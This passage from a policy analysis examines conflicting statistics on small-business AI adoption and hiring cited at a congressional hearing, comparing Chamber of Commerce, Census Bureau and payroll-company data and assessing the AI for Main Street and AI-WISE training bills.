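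Williams's remark could be based on any of these surveys, but they are weak guides to small firms in general. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* is based on 1,256 respondents, all participants in the bank's own program for business owners. Small Business Expo reached its total by adding the 35.2 percent of owners who were experimenting with AI to the 36.2 percent who used it regularly. Intuit had 34,364 respondents across four countries, but even a sample that large would be skewed if owners who like software were more likely to answer. If Williams compared one of these results with the Chamber's figure for 2023, some of the tripling comes from differences between the two surveys.

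Crenshaw's 58 percent comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 2025 survey, which its technology center ran with Teneo Research and published on August 18, 2025. It is the share of firms that "self-identified" as users of generative AI, up from 40 percent in the Chamber's *The Impact of Tech on US Small Business* (2024). The Chamber's online summary of the 2025 results gives no sample size, interview dates, size cutoff or weighting, so readers can't judge from it how well the respondents represent small firms. The Association for Competitive Technology repeated the 58 percent in its statement to the committee, citing only the Chamber.

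The 58 percent may not measure generative AI alone. The Chamber also published the shares of small firms in each state that use "an AI platform" and that use "generative AI chatbots". In the median state, counting the District of Columbia as one, the first share was 59 percent and the second was 44 percent. The national figure is much closer to the first. Some of the difference could come from image generators and similar tools, which are generative AI but not chatbots. The state figures also vary widely. Maine's share for AI platforms was 77 percent and neighboring New Hampshire's was 44 percent, probably more because of small state samples than because of differences between the two economies.

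The lowest figure comes from *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), published by the SBA's Office of Advocacy, an independent office that researches small firms and represents their interests in government. The office used the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau's recurring survey of employers and the main official source on their AI use. It counted firms with fewer than 250 employees as small, though the usual limit is 500. AI use among these firms had risen from 6.3 to 8.8 percent in six months. The rate for large firms was 10.5 percent, according to ASBN.

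| | Williams | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | SBA Office of Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of small firms | Nearly 75% | 58% | 8.8% |
| Use counted | AI "in some form" | Generative AI, by the firm's own account | AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks |
| Period | "Today" (July 2026) | Interview dates unstated; published August 2025 | Latest survey rounds before September 2025 |
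| Respondents | Unknown | Teneo survey; number unstated | About 200,000 firms contacted every two weeks; roughly 16% answered |
| Size cutoff | Unknown | Unstated | Fewer than 250 employees |
| Weighting | Unknown | Unstated | Census survey weights |

The BTOS contact and response figures are averages from *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), which pooled answers from about 164,500 companies.

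### How a new question raised the official rate

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts each business once every 12 weeks for a year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The sample leaves out farms and businesses without employees. Most American small businesses have no employees, so the survey excludes most of them by design, including, for example, a freelance designer who works alone and uses a chatbot all day.

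Until the fall of 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could correctly answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which includes advertising, so the same bakery would now answer yes.

The national rate jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). It rose that quickly because the bureau had begun to count uses that already existed. The Economic Innovation Group traced the older measure from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, so AI use was also growing, but much more slowly than the jump suggests. By the time of the hearing, the 8.8 percent figure was a poor guide to AI use because it was ten months old and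 came from a question the bureau no longer asked.

Even the new rate is probably low. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European ratio of production use to overall use to the American production figure for early 2025, which was about 7 percent. They estimated that 34 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose, twice the rate in the reworded BTOS later that year. The economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds people of uses they don't think of when asked a general question. Their estimate assumes that American firms divide their AI use among departments much as European firms do, which may not be true.

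### One hundred firms, three adoption rates

The same firms can produce all of these rates even if they all answer honestly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 small firms behave as follows.

| What the firm does with AI | Firms | Old Census question | New Census question | "Do you use any of these AI tools?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in the past two weeks to make what it sells | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
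| Used it in the past two weeks, but only for marketing, bookkeeping or other support | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turns to a chatbot now and then, but not in the past two weeks | 30 | No | No | Yes |
| Has AI features in its other software, which the owner thinks of as AI only after seeing a list | 26 | No | No | Yes |
| Doesn't use AI | 26 | No | No | No |
| **Adoption rate** | **100** | **9%** | **18%** | **74%** |

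In this example, the old Census question gives something close to the Office of Advocacy's figure, and the loosest question gives Williams's. The two-week limit makes a big difference because a shop that asks a chatbot for help once a month will usually answer no. Including a list of tools in the question also makes a big difference. The 26 firms with AI in their accounting or email software may be getting more out of it than the 30 that occasionally open a chatbot, but most surveys can't distinguish between the two groups.

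Who replies to a survey can distort a rate just as much. Suppose a company emails a technology survey to 1,000 firms, 180 of which used AI in the past two weeks. Users find the subject interesting, and 30 percent of them (54 firms) reply, compared with only 10 percent of the others (82 firms). The survey then shows that 40 percent of firms use AI, although the true figure is 18 percent. Weighting the replies by size and industry would not remove this error if users are more likely than non-users to reply in every size group and industry.

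The BTOS could have the same problem. Only about 10 percent of firms, or some 117,000 businesses, responded from November 2025 to February 2026. But the bureau samples employers across the economy and asks mostly about topics such as revenue, hiring and prices, so an owner's interest in AI should have less effect on who replies. That is a good reason to trust the BTOS more than a survey of a company's own customers or program participants.

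### The newest figures

In the two weeks to May 3, 2026, 19.8 percent of employers used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate had stayed between 17 and 20 percent since December. It was 37 percent for firms with at least 250 employees, 32 percent for those with 100 to 249, and below 20 percent for those with four or fewer. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows much the same pattern on August 9, its latest date, with roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

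Firms expected AI use to grow only gradually. Between 20 and 23 percent told the Census Bureau that they would be using AI within six months. Such plans have proved fairly accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found in an April note that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use had risen in line with those plans by the end of June.

Private surveys kept finding rates more than three times as high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published on October 2, found that 66 percent of small firms used AI. The Chamber described this as eight points more than in 2025, which makes sense only if the earlier 58 percent also referred to AI in general. It called the new share "nearly 3 times" that of 2023, so its newest survey doesn't support Williams's July claim of "more than triple" either. *Small Business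 Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that a November survey by the payroll company Gusto also put use at two-thirds of owners.

The Federal Reserve banks' survey of small firms produces estimates between those of the Census and the private surveys. The San Francisco Fed's *Early Findings on Small Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of respondents in the 2024 round, including sole proprietors, used AI or planned to. The more recent figure cited above, nearly half, covers only employers and only current use, so the two figures don't show a trend. The Fed reaches owners through business organizations rather than random sampling, but it has no AI product to sell. About half is a reasonable guess for the share of small employers that use AI at all, as opposed to in the past two weeks.

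### Differences by industry

Crenshaw's figure was about half for shops, restaurants and other brick-and-mortar businesses, compared with about 70 percent for smaller technology firms and 65 percent for smaller entertainment companies. ACT's figure for small technology firms is lower, at 62 percent, even though it counts AI of any kind.

The Census Bureau's figures rank industries in a similar order but show much larger gaps between them. In May 2026 the rate of AI use was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software, film and broadcasting, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail. Crenshaw's rate for technology firms was less than twice the Census rate for information companies, but his rate for shops and restaurants was more than three times the Census rate for retailers. The categories don't match exactly, and the Census figures include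 large firms, but the contrast may be explained by retailers using AI more casually. A software company that uses AI probably does so every day and would count as a user under any definition. A gift shop may use it only to write a holiday newsletter, which only a loosely worded survey would count.

None of the three sectors showed a significant change between December and May. Retailers did not seem to expect one soon, since only about 17 percent planned to use AI in the following six months. The ordinary shops that Congress usually means by "Main Street" are well behind, and on the official measure they were not catching up in early 2026.

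### Whether small firms are catching up

Official data from September 2025 supported Williams's claim that small firms were closing the gap with big corporations. Six months earlier, the Office of Advocacy had found that 11.1 percent of large firms used AI, compared with 6.3 percent of small firms. By September the gap had shrunk from 4.8 points to 1.7, and the office estimated that small firms were about a year behind. Some of the narrowing came from a drop in the large firms' rate to 10.5 percent, which was more likely statistical noise than a sign of large companies abandoning AI.

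Under the reworded question, large firms were using AI at almost twice the rate of small ones in May 2026, about 37 percent compared with 20 percent. The small-firm figure is the national rate of 19.8 percent, which is very nearly the rate for firms with fewer than 250 employees because larger firms make up only about 1 percent of employers. ASBN gave the same ratio for early 2024, before the supposed catch-up. Large companies have human resources, marketing and IT departments where AI is useful, and the old question left out those uses, so it probably hid much of the gap.

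The U.S. Census Bureau found that between December and May, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Bonney and colleagues had described a J-shaped pattern, in which the very smallest firms use AI a little more than those slightly larger and the biggest use it most. By August, use simply increased with firm size. These figures suggest that the gap between small and large firms was growing, though a few months are too short to establish a trend.

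In 2017 and 2018, larger firms were more likely to use AI in producing goods and services, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024). Using AI then usually meant hiring specialists and preparing data, which few small firms could afford. Chatbots require neither, so some researchers have argued that generative AI could help small firms catch up. It has surely helped them start using AI, but large companies have access to the same tools and also have staff to work out how to use them.

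Williams's claim about speed has stronger support. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that AI has spread among small businesses faster than electricity, personal computers or the internet did. But a technology can spread quickly among small firms and even faster among large ones, and the paper also found that substantial gaps in adoption persisted.

### How much firms use it

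Adoption rates count a firm that writes one advertisement a month with a chatbot the same as one that runs its ordering, bookkeeping and customer service on AI. Most users are closer to the first. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The most common functions were sales and marketing, at 52 percent of users, and strategy and business development, at 45 percent. Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported that workers used it for writing or editing, and about half that workers used it to look things up.

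The contrast was even sharper in a Goldman Sachs survey, where 76 percent of owners used AI but only 14 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners were in a business program, so the share among small firms generally is probably lower. ACT's figure of 45 percent for small technology firms shows how much companies that build software differ from the rest. Neither group's figures are a reliable guide to a typical restaurant.

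Firm-level rates can also understate how many people work with AI. In the winter survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but those firms were larger on average, so the rate weighted by employment was 32 percent. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, so some owners evidently answer no while their staff use chatbots. Those firms probably have no AI policy, and an adviser who asked only the owner would not learn that the staff use AI.

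JPMorganChase counted small businesses' payments to AI services instead of relying on self-reports. It found many customers moving from occasional to regular purchases and buying a wider range of services, which suggests that firms already using AI are using it more. The method misses firms that use only free chatbots, which may be a large share of the smallest firms. But an owner who keeps paying for a tool every month has presumably found a use for it, so regular payments are much stronger evidence of use than survey answers.

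## Whether AI adds jobs in small firms

Small firms may use AI instead of hiring, but Williams suggested to the committee that it was leading them to add workers. He said that 82 percent of small businesses using AI had increased their workforce over the past year. We can't tell from that figure how AI affected hiring without knowing what share of firms without AI also added workers. Better studies suggest that small firms hire somewhat more after adopting AI, but none proves that AI is the reason.

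### Where the 82 percent comes from

The Association for Competitive Technology used the same figure in its statement to the committee and attributed it to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's August 2025 report. According to that report, 85 percent of small firms using AI had increased their sales over the past year, 84 percent their profits and 82 percent their workforce. The report doesn't include the question that owners answered or a matching figure for firms without AI. Teneo surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees online in June 2025, according to the report; the Chamber's web summary omits these details. The "past year" therefore ended 13 months before Williams spoke.

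The closest thing to a comparison is a chart of growth by the number of technologies a firm uses, such as search engines and accounting software. The figures for sales, profits and employment are all between 77 and 82 percent, even for firms with one technology or none. The accompanying text gives sales figures as high as 86 percent, which doesn't quite match the chart. In both, most firms in the survey had grown, and the AI users were not unusual in this.

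It is hard to believe that so many small firms were growing. If 58 percent of small firms used AI and 82 percent of those added workers, then about 48 percent of all small firms added workers even if no other firm did. The chart implies a share closer to 80 percent. Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which come from employers' unemployment insurance records, normally show well under half of workplaces adding staff over a year. The comparison is imperfect because the data count single locations rather than whole firms.

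Other answers in the survey also look odd. More respondents reported using a chatbot at work (44 percent) than an email service with a spam blocker (42 percent), and 37 percent reported using a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform. Either these owners were unusually keen on technology or some of them answered carelessly. In Virginia, 57 percent of AI users had added workers, while in Alaska all of them had, but such differences mean little because the survey reached only about 44 AI users per state on average.

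Some firms in the 82 percent may also have hired before they started using AI. The Chamber found that 55 percent of small firms using AI had used it for a year or less. A café that hired two baristas in September 2024 and first tried a chatbot the following April would still count toward the 82 percent.

### How a firm count can mislead

Even a perfect sample could produce the 82 percent figure if AI had created no jobs. As noted earlier, growing firms are more likely to adopt AI. JPMorganChase found that more recently founded businesses were more likely to use AI from the start, and young firms that survive tend to grow faster than old ones. A survey also misses firms that closed during the year, which makes small firms as a whole look healthier.

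In this example, the numbers are illustrative and AI has no effect on hiring. Of 1,000 small firms, half have rising demand and add workers. Three-quarters of the growing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

| | Firms using AI | Firms not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start of the year | 500 | 500 |
| Added workers | 375 | 125 |
| Stayed open without adding workers | 82 | 332 |
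| Closed | 43 | 43 |
| Share of all firms that added workers | 75% | 25% |
| Share of surviving firms that added workers | 82% | 27% |

A survey of the surviving firms would show a 55-point gap between those that use AI and those that don't. Most of the gap comes from which firms chose to adopt AI, and the closures add a little more. If firms that wasted money on AI were more likely to close, the survey would also miss that harm.

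Relying on owners' own reports adds more uncertainty. An owner who replaced two departing employees may remember adding staff, even though headcount stayed flat. A seaside restaurant owner surveyed in June may count summer staff. Payroll records would avoid most of these errors.

### The Chamber's October 2026 figures

The Chamber's next annual survey asked owners more directly about AI's effect on jobs, but the Chamber has presented the answers in two ways. Its October 2 summary page reported that 47 percent of small businesses say AI is creating jobs, while 6 percent say it is enabling them to reduce headcount. A press release from the same day, *The Chamber’s Free Enterprise Opportunity Tour Rolls into Detroit* (2026), counted only permanent jobs, which put the first share at 25 percent, and called this a "four-to-one advantage". By the end of the month, the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Hosted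 Small Business AI Forum* (2026) was using the 47 percent figure and described the advantage as "nearly eight-to-one".

The larger share most likely includes temporary or contract work. If so, nearly half the firms that said AI was creating jobs reported no permanent ones.

Both ratios count firms rather than jobs. If 25 firms in 100 each add one worker and 6 each cut five, the group loses five jobs, even though firms adding jobs outnumber firms cutting them by about four to one. The actual changes may be much more favorable, but the ratios don't measure them. Owners also have to judge how many people they would have employed without AI, which is hard to know.

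This time the Chamber compared AI users with non-users. According to the press release, users were "10% more likely" to have added headcount, which fits the seven-point gap mentioned earlier if about 70 percent of non-users and 77 percent of users added workers. These shares are only an inference, but they would mean that most firms without AI were growing too, which a figure for users alone would not show.

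Neil Bradley, the Chamber's policy chief, said policymakers should take the evidence seriously and avoid restricting tools that help small firms hire. The seven-point gap is weak support for his position because it may only reflect which firms adopt AI.

Other business surveys have similar limits. Intuit found that four times as many US businesses reported AI-driven hiring as reported cuts, according to company material on the website of WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station. On the day of the hearing, the Chamber's foundation published a survey of 750 owners. Fwu and Cosar (2026), in *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire*, said it showed a picture "more practical than alarming." Among firms using AI, 65 percent said it had affected hiring and personnel decisions, according to TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI related changes to roles and workload*,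 but that could mean more hiring, less hiring or a different kind of applicant.

### What firms told the Census Bureau

In official data, by contrast, more than 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. The firms used AI to assist workers (44 percent) far more often than to replace tasks (10 percent) or create new ones (11 percent). Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, cited these findings in *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), her July 29 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. They come from work by Bonney and colleagues, who used the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS).

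The Census figure of fewer than 5 percent doesn't contradict the 82 percent, because a firm can add workers for reasons unrelated to AI. It is much harder to reconcile with the Chamber's 47 percent, since both figures depend on owners' views of what AI did to their staffing. The Census figure covers firms of all sizes, but small ones make up nearly all employers, and the gap is too large for both figures to describe the same population. The Census figure deserves more weight because the bureau's sampling is better and it has no position on AI policy to defend.

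### Studies that follow the same firms

The best study of small firms so far is Gusto's *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster*, published in September 2026. The payroll company compared quarterly headcounts at 1,593 customers that had told it in April 2025 that they used generative AI with those at 669 that knew about AI but hadn't adopted it. The headcounts came from payroll records rather than owners' memories.

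Gusto used an event study. For each adopter, it measured the change in headcount since the quarter before adoption and subtracted the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted AI or never did. If adopters grew by an average of 10 percent, from 8 employees to 8.8, while the comparison firms grew by 3 percent, the estimated difference would be 7 percentage points. Because each firm's growth is measured from its own starting point, it doesn't matter if adopters were larger to begin with. Headcounts in the two groups had also moved in parallel before adoption, which makes it less likely that adopters were already growing faster.

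Gusto found that adopters' headcount was about 7 percent higher than the comparison firms' after a year. Among firms with fewer than 10 employees the difference was about 10 percent, and at small health care, education and similar businesses it was 19 percent. Firms with 10 to 24 employees showed no measurable change. The new hires were mostly people who serve customers or do the firm's main work, such as therapists, teachers, technicians and cooks. Gusto's explanation is that AI does some of the owner's paperwork, which leaves time to serve more customers and eventually gives the firm a reason to hire.

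That is plausible, but Gusto calls the result a correlation, and Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) repeated Gusto's warning that early adopters may differ in ways the data don't show. For example, a dentist who has just decided to open a second treatment room might start using AI and hire a hygienist in the same few months. Similar earlier growth at firms that did and didn't adopt AI can't rule this out, because the decision to expand is new.

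Two details in the results strengthen this doubt. Firms that used AI only for everyday tasks saw the same hiring gains as firms that had built it deep into their operations. Gusto presents this as good news for owners who can't afford a large investment, but if AI were causing the hiring, heavier use should probably produce more of it. The effect is also surprisingly large. Gusto's *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses* reports that employment at small businesses grew by 9.6 percent over nearly three years, starting in January 2023. For AI to explain the hiring gains at the smallest firms, a chatbot would have to add about that much in a single year.

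Owners also reported only the year they first used AI, so some hiring that Gusto counts as coming after adoption may have come before it. The April 2025 survey couldn't include firms that had adopted AI but already closed.

The effects were smaller and less consistent in Gusto's earlier research. Gusto scored 7,700 small firms by how relevant AI was to their employees' occupations. Firms that became more exposed to AI by this measure had 1.6 percent more employees six months later, according to Accounting Today's *AI connected to slightly more hiring*. But the measure doesn't track whether firms use AI, so a builder who hires a bookkeeper becomes more exposed even if neither of them uses it.

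New firms may need fewer people. Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* compared information and professional services firms founded in 2024 with those founded in 2023, when AI tools were less common. The newer firms had about 6 percent fewer employees after 12 months, while other industries showed no discernible difference. Both Gusto findings could be right, because AI might let a founder delay the first hire and then help the business grow enough to need one. Axios drew a similar conclusion. Other conditions also changed between 2023 and 2024, and comparing founding years can't separate their effects from AI's.

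Another way to improve on surveys is to measure AI use through spending. *Research Suggests Jobs May be Safer at Companies that Embrace AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a study that combined AI spending with workforce records at nearly 22,000 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026. But companies choose how much AI to buy, so differences in employment between them may not be due to AI.

### Young workers and people working alone

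Employment can fall for some workers even when it is stable across the economy. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

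Small American firms show some of the same pattern. Their total employment grew by 9.6 percent, but Gusto found that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by only 3.4 percent. In those occupations, the number of workers aged 22 to 28 fell and the number of older workers rose. A firm that replaces a junior bookkeeper with AI and hires two experienced technicians would count as a success in the Chamber's survey, even though people starting out in bookkeeping would have one fewer job open to them.

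Palagashvili told the senators that AI's role in the weak market for young workers remains uncertain. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Young people in less exposed groups have had trouble too. Payroll data also exclude people who become self-employed instead of taking a job.

That last gap matters for small business policy because a person working alone is a small business. Palagashvili reported that applications to start businesses with no sign of plans to hire rose by 26.8 percent between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026 in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as professional services and finance, and fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Applications from businesses more likely to hire fell by 6.4 percent in the exposed sectors. Solo self-employment in the ten most exposed occupations was 20 percent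 higher in 2025 than in 2022–2023, while it barely changed in the ten least exposed. She stressed that these patterns don't establish AI as the cause.

In the sectors where AI should help most, the growth in new businesses was among those that looked unlikely to employ anyone. This complicates the Chamber's claim that its job findings help explain record numbers of new businesses, because the number of small businesses can grow without adding jobs in them. Some founders may prefer to work alone, and others may have failed to find a job.

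Palagashvili's main complaint about the data is that the government doesn't routinely link its survey of firms' AI use to its separate records of hiring and pay. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill, would add questions on AI to several federal surveys. She wants Congress to go further and have agencies securely link firms' answers to employment and earnings records. Researchers could then compare hiring at firms with and without AI, on a larger scale than a payroll company's data allows, and see which firms closed.

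### A trial that could settle the question

Linked records would not solve the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI, but a randomized trial would. Small Business Development Centers could invite more owners to apply for AI tools and coaching than they can serve, then choose participants by lottery. Researchers would follow both groups through payroll records for two or three years, counting closed firms as having no employees. Because chance would decide which firms got help, a lasting difference in headcount would be good evidence that the help caused it.

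Palagashvili cites a field experiment in which AI raised startups' task completion, customer acquisition and revenue without reducing their demand for labor. But startups are a poor guide to other small firms, such as barbershops, and finding no reduction in demand for labor does not show that AI adds jobs.

A trial with ordinary small firms would have to be large. Suppose annual headcount growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible when one hire can raise a firm's staff by a quarter. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, researchers would need roughly 16 × (40 ÷ 5)² firms in each group, or about 1,000. But many owners in the control group would use AI anyway, and some of those offered help with AI would ignore it. If the offer changed AI use at only one firm in four, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 1.25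 points, and the trial would need about 16,000 firms per group.

Even then, a bakery that hires because AI helped it win customers from the bakery next door may add no jobs to the town. To find out whether small firms as a whole employ more people, researchers would have to randomize the offer by town and compare the towns' total employment.

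## What holds owners back, and what the training bills would do

Crenshaw listed three obstacles among small firms that haven't adopted generative AI, ASBN reported: regulatory uncertainty (about a third), doubt about how the technology applies to them (another third) and a lack of trained workers (roughly one in five). By the Chamber's count, 42 percent of small firms don't use generative AI, so the first two obstacles each affect about 14 percent of all small firms and the third about 8 percent. Some firms may face more than one.

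The House has passed two bills to address owners' lack of knowledge about AI, the AI for Main Street Act and the AI-WISE Act. Neither authorizes new money or does much about regulatory uncertainty. The evidence that training helps is also weaker than the bills' wide margins of passage would suggest.

### Which obstacles matter most

Crenshaw's figures record the reasons owners give, which may not be what stops them. An owner who has never thought much about AI may pick "regulatory uncertainty" because a survey lists it as an answer. The figures don't show how many of these owners would start using AI if legislators settled the rules.

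Census Bureau economists found a more basic obstacle in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). The most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. The data come from the winter of 2023–24, when chatbots could do much less, so fewer owners would probably say this now. The answer is also ambiguous. One roofer may give it because he tried a chatbot and found no use for it, and another because he doesn't know that a chatbot can draft an estimate from his notes. Training could change the second roofer's mind, but the first may be right about his business.

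Representative Hillary Scholten, a Michigan Democrat, cited another Census figure when the committee debated the two bills in November 2025. Nearly one in four businesses did not know whether they would use AI in production within six months, according to the House Committee on Small Business' markup transcript (2026). She called this "untenable", which is too strong, because many firms have no pressing reason to decide and the figure came from the older Census question, which covered only production.

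In *Lawmakers Propose Support Measures to Help Main Street Adopt AI*, the business news site PYMNTS listed limited technical staff, tight budgets and uncertainty about how to evaluate vendors as obstacles to adopting AI. At the November markup, Williams said small firms were struggling because of limited resources, lack of training and concerns about cybersecurity. He did not mention regulation, though eight months later Republicans on his committee treated avoiding new compliance requirements as the priority.

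All these sources suggest that many owners don't know enough about AI to judge whether they need it. Regulatory uncertainty is prominent only in the Chamber's figures, and the Chamber lobbies against AI rules. That uncertainty may still be a serious obstacle for some firms. A clinic or lender that uses AI to make decisions about people has more reason to worry about new laws than a florist who uses it to write captions.

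### Whether training works

Giving owners an AI tool does not reliably help them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month randomized trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. One group received an AI business mentor on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other received a standard business guide.

The researchers found no average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who were doing well before the trial did about 15 percent better with the AI mentor, but those who were doing badly did about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked it for advice, but the weaker entrepreneurs seem to have lost out because they asked about harder problems, where generic advice can do damage. For example, an owner trying to rescue a failing shop risks more by acting on a bad answer than one who wants a better sign.

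This is some of the best evidence for Cisneros's concern that AI could widen gaps among small businesses. It also suggests that training should teach owners what they can safely ask an AI model and when to get other help. But the trial tested access to AI rather than a course on using it, so it can't show that training would have prevented the losses. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in 2026, which might handle the harder questions better. The explanation about harder problems is less certain than the main result because it comes from an exploratory reading of the chat logs.

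The most relevant American trial of training, Project GATE, predates chatbots. It offered free entrepreneurship training, some of it taught by SBDCs, to a randomly chosen half of more than 4,000 applicants in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Maine. In *Behind the GATE Experiment* (2015), Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman reported that the offer made people more likely to own a business in the short run, but they found no evidence of longer-lasting effects. Many of the applicants hoped to start a business, while the AI bills are mainly for existing owners, who can use a lesson right away. Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that SBDC training has large effects just because owners like it.

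Results from poorer countries are somewhat better. In 2021, the World Bank economist David McKenzie combined many randomized trials of small-business training and estimated that the training raised sales and profits by 5 to 10 percent on average. An effect of that size would justify a cheap course, but a single owner couldn't detect it, because sales can easily change by more than that from year to year. Testimonials are therefore a poor way to judge a program.

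### The Detroit program

The Detroit program that Hoang described to the committee is the University of Michigan's Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project. Since 2016, students and faculty have given Detroit firms free help with marketing, accounting, law and technology. The project serves about 350 businesses a year and has helped nearly 1,700 in all, about 90 percent of them minority-owned, according to the university's *U-M's Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project leans into AI to support small businesses*.

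A university grant paid for the first AI workshops, which the project tested with four community partners. Hoang's company, BoodleBox, then became a corporate sponsor. *University of Michigan's DNEP and BoodleBox Partner to Bring AI Tools* (2025), a press release from the project, said that 120 Detroit businesses, including salons, restaurants and construction companies, would get hands-on experience with several companies' AI models. The university later described 120 free licenses divided among businesses, students and community partners, so fewer than 120 businesses could have received their own.

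BoodleBox's software gives users feedback on each prompt and suggests which AI agent to try when the current one can't answer. Christie Baer, the project's managing director, said this makes AI skills easier to teach. The project has also begun to build its own tools. A law student made a chatbot called Bambini that answers legal and regulatory questions for daycares and preschools, and the project planned a financial dashboard for owners who have no finance chief. Narrow tools like these may help a daycare owner more than a general course on AI, because someone with legal training has already thought about which questions matter, though someone still has to check the tools whenever the rules change.

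None of the encouraging results the project has published measures the effect of AI. Robyn Childers, co-owner of a yoga and wellness center, credited the students' research with raising her revenue by 30 percent within ten months, but the project quoted her in August 2025, a month before the AI workshops began. DaNita Weddle, who sells leather gloves with interchangeable charms, had about $20,000 in sales in 2025, about $2,300 (13 percent) more than the year before. She credits market research by students and a new inventory system that saved her hours of work, and the university does not say that she used AI.

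These stories support a different part of Hoang's case, the value of human coaches. Owners can come back to the project after the semester ends, which Baer considers really important, and three self-taught technologists from Detroit neighborhoods now give other owners one-on-one help. But this help takes many people. The project said in 2025 that it used 500 students a year, more than one for each business it serves. SBDCs at universities could recruit students too, but a center with a few paid advisers can't give every client that much attention.

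### What the AI for Main Street Act requires

Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican, and Scholten sponsored the bill that would give SBDCs a duty to teach AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI for Main Street Act* (H.R. 5764) adds one item to the list of SBDC services in the Small Business Act. Centers would have to help small firms evaluate AI for their operations, by giving them information, guidance and training on:

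- best practices for using AI;
- using AI to plan for unexpected circumstances, protect data and intellectual property, improve cybersecurity, comply with regulations and improve customers' trust;
- building AI into the business.

The centers would also have to reach out to small firms about AI "to the extent practical."

The word "evaluate" is useful because it lets an adviser tell an owner that AI is not worth adopting. But the bill sets no minimum number of hours or clients, no qualifications for advisers and no requirement to report results. A center that hired an AI specialist and one that ran an occasional webinar could both plausibly say they had complied.

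Some centers already do this work. Alford told the committee that the bill builds on AIU, an AI training program from America's SBDC, the centers' national association. For centers that take part, the bill would mostly write existing practice into law. It would matter more where the local center has done little about AI.

The bill's last section authorizes no additional money to carry out the bill. Its heading refers to CutGo, short for "cut as you go", a House practice that discourages new spending without matching cuts. Congress could still give SBDCs more money in the annual spending bills, but this bill does not entitle them to any.

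### What the AI-WISE Act requires

Scholten's other AI bill, with Montana Republican Troy Downing, is the *Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises Act* (H.R. 5784). It would require the SBA itself to publish free lessons about AI on one of its existing online learning platforms within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The bill lists ten subjects. Several would help an owner decide whether to use AI: how models work and where they fail, which tasks they can do reliably, and whether a tool meets a real need and is worth adopting. Others are about using it safely, by keeping the information typed into a tool private, managing risks and keeping people involved in important decisions. The rest cover recognizing AI-generated output, keeping up with new developments, understanding the terms that apply to users and working with outside providers.

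That is a good syllabus. The lesson on reliable tasks is close to what the weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya seem to have needed. But the SBA would have to cover the ten subjects, and keep the lessons accurate and current, only "to the extent practicable". AI changes so quickly that lessons on what chatbots can't do would need revising several times a year, and the bill authorizes no money for that either.

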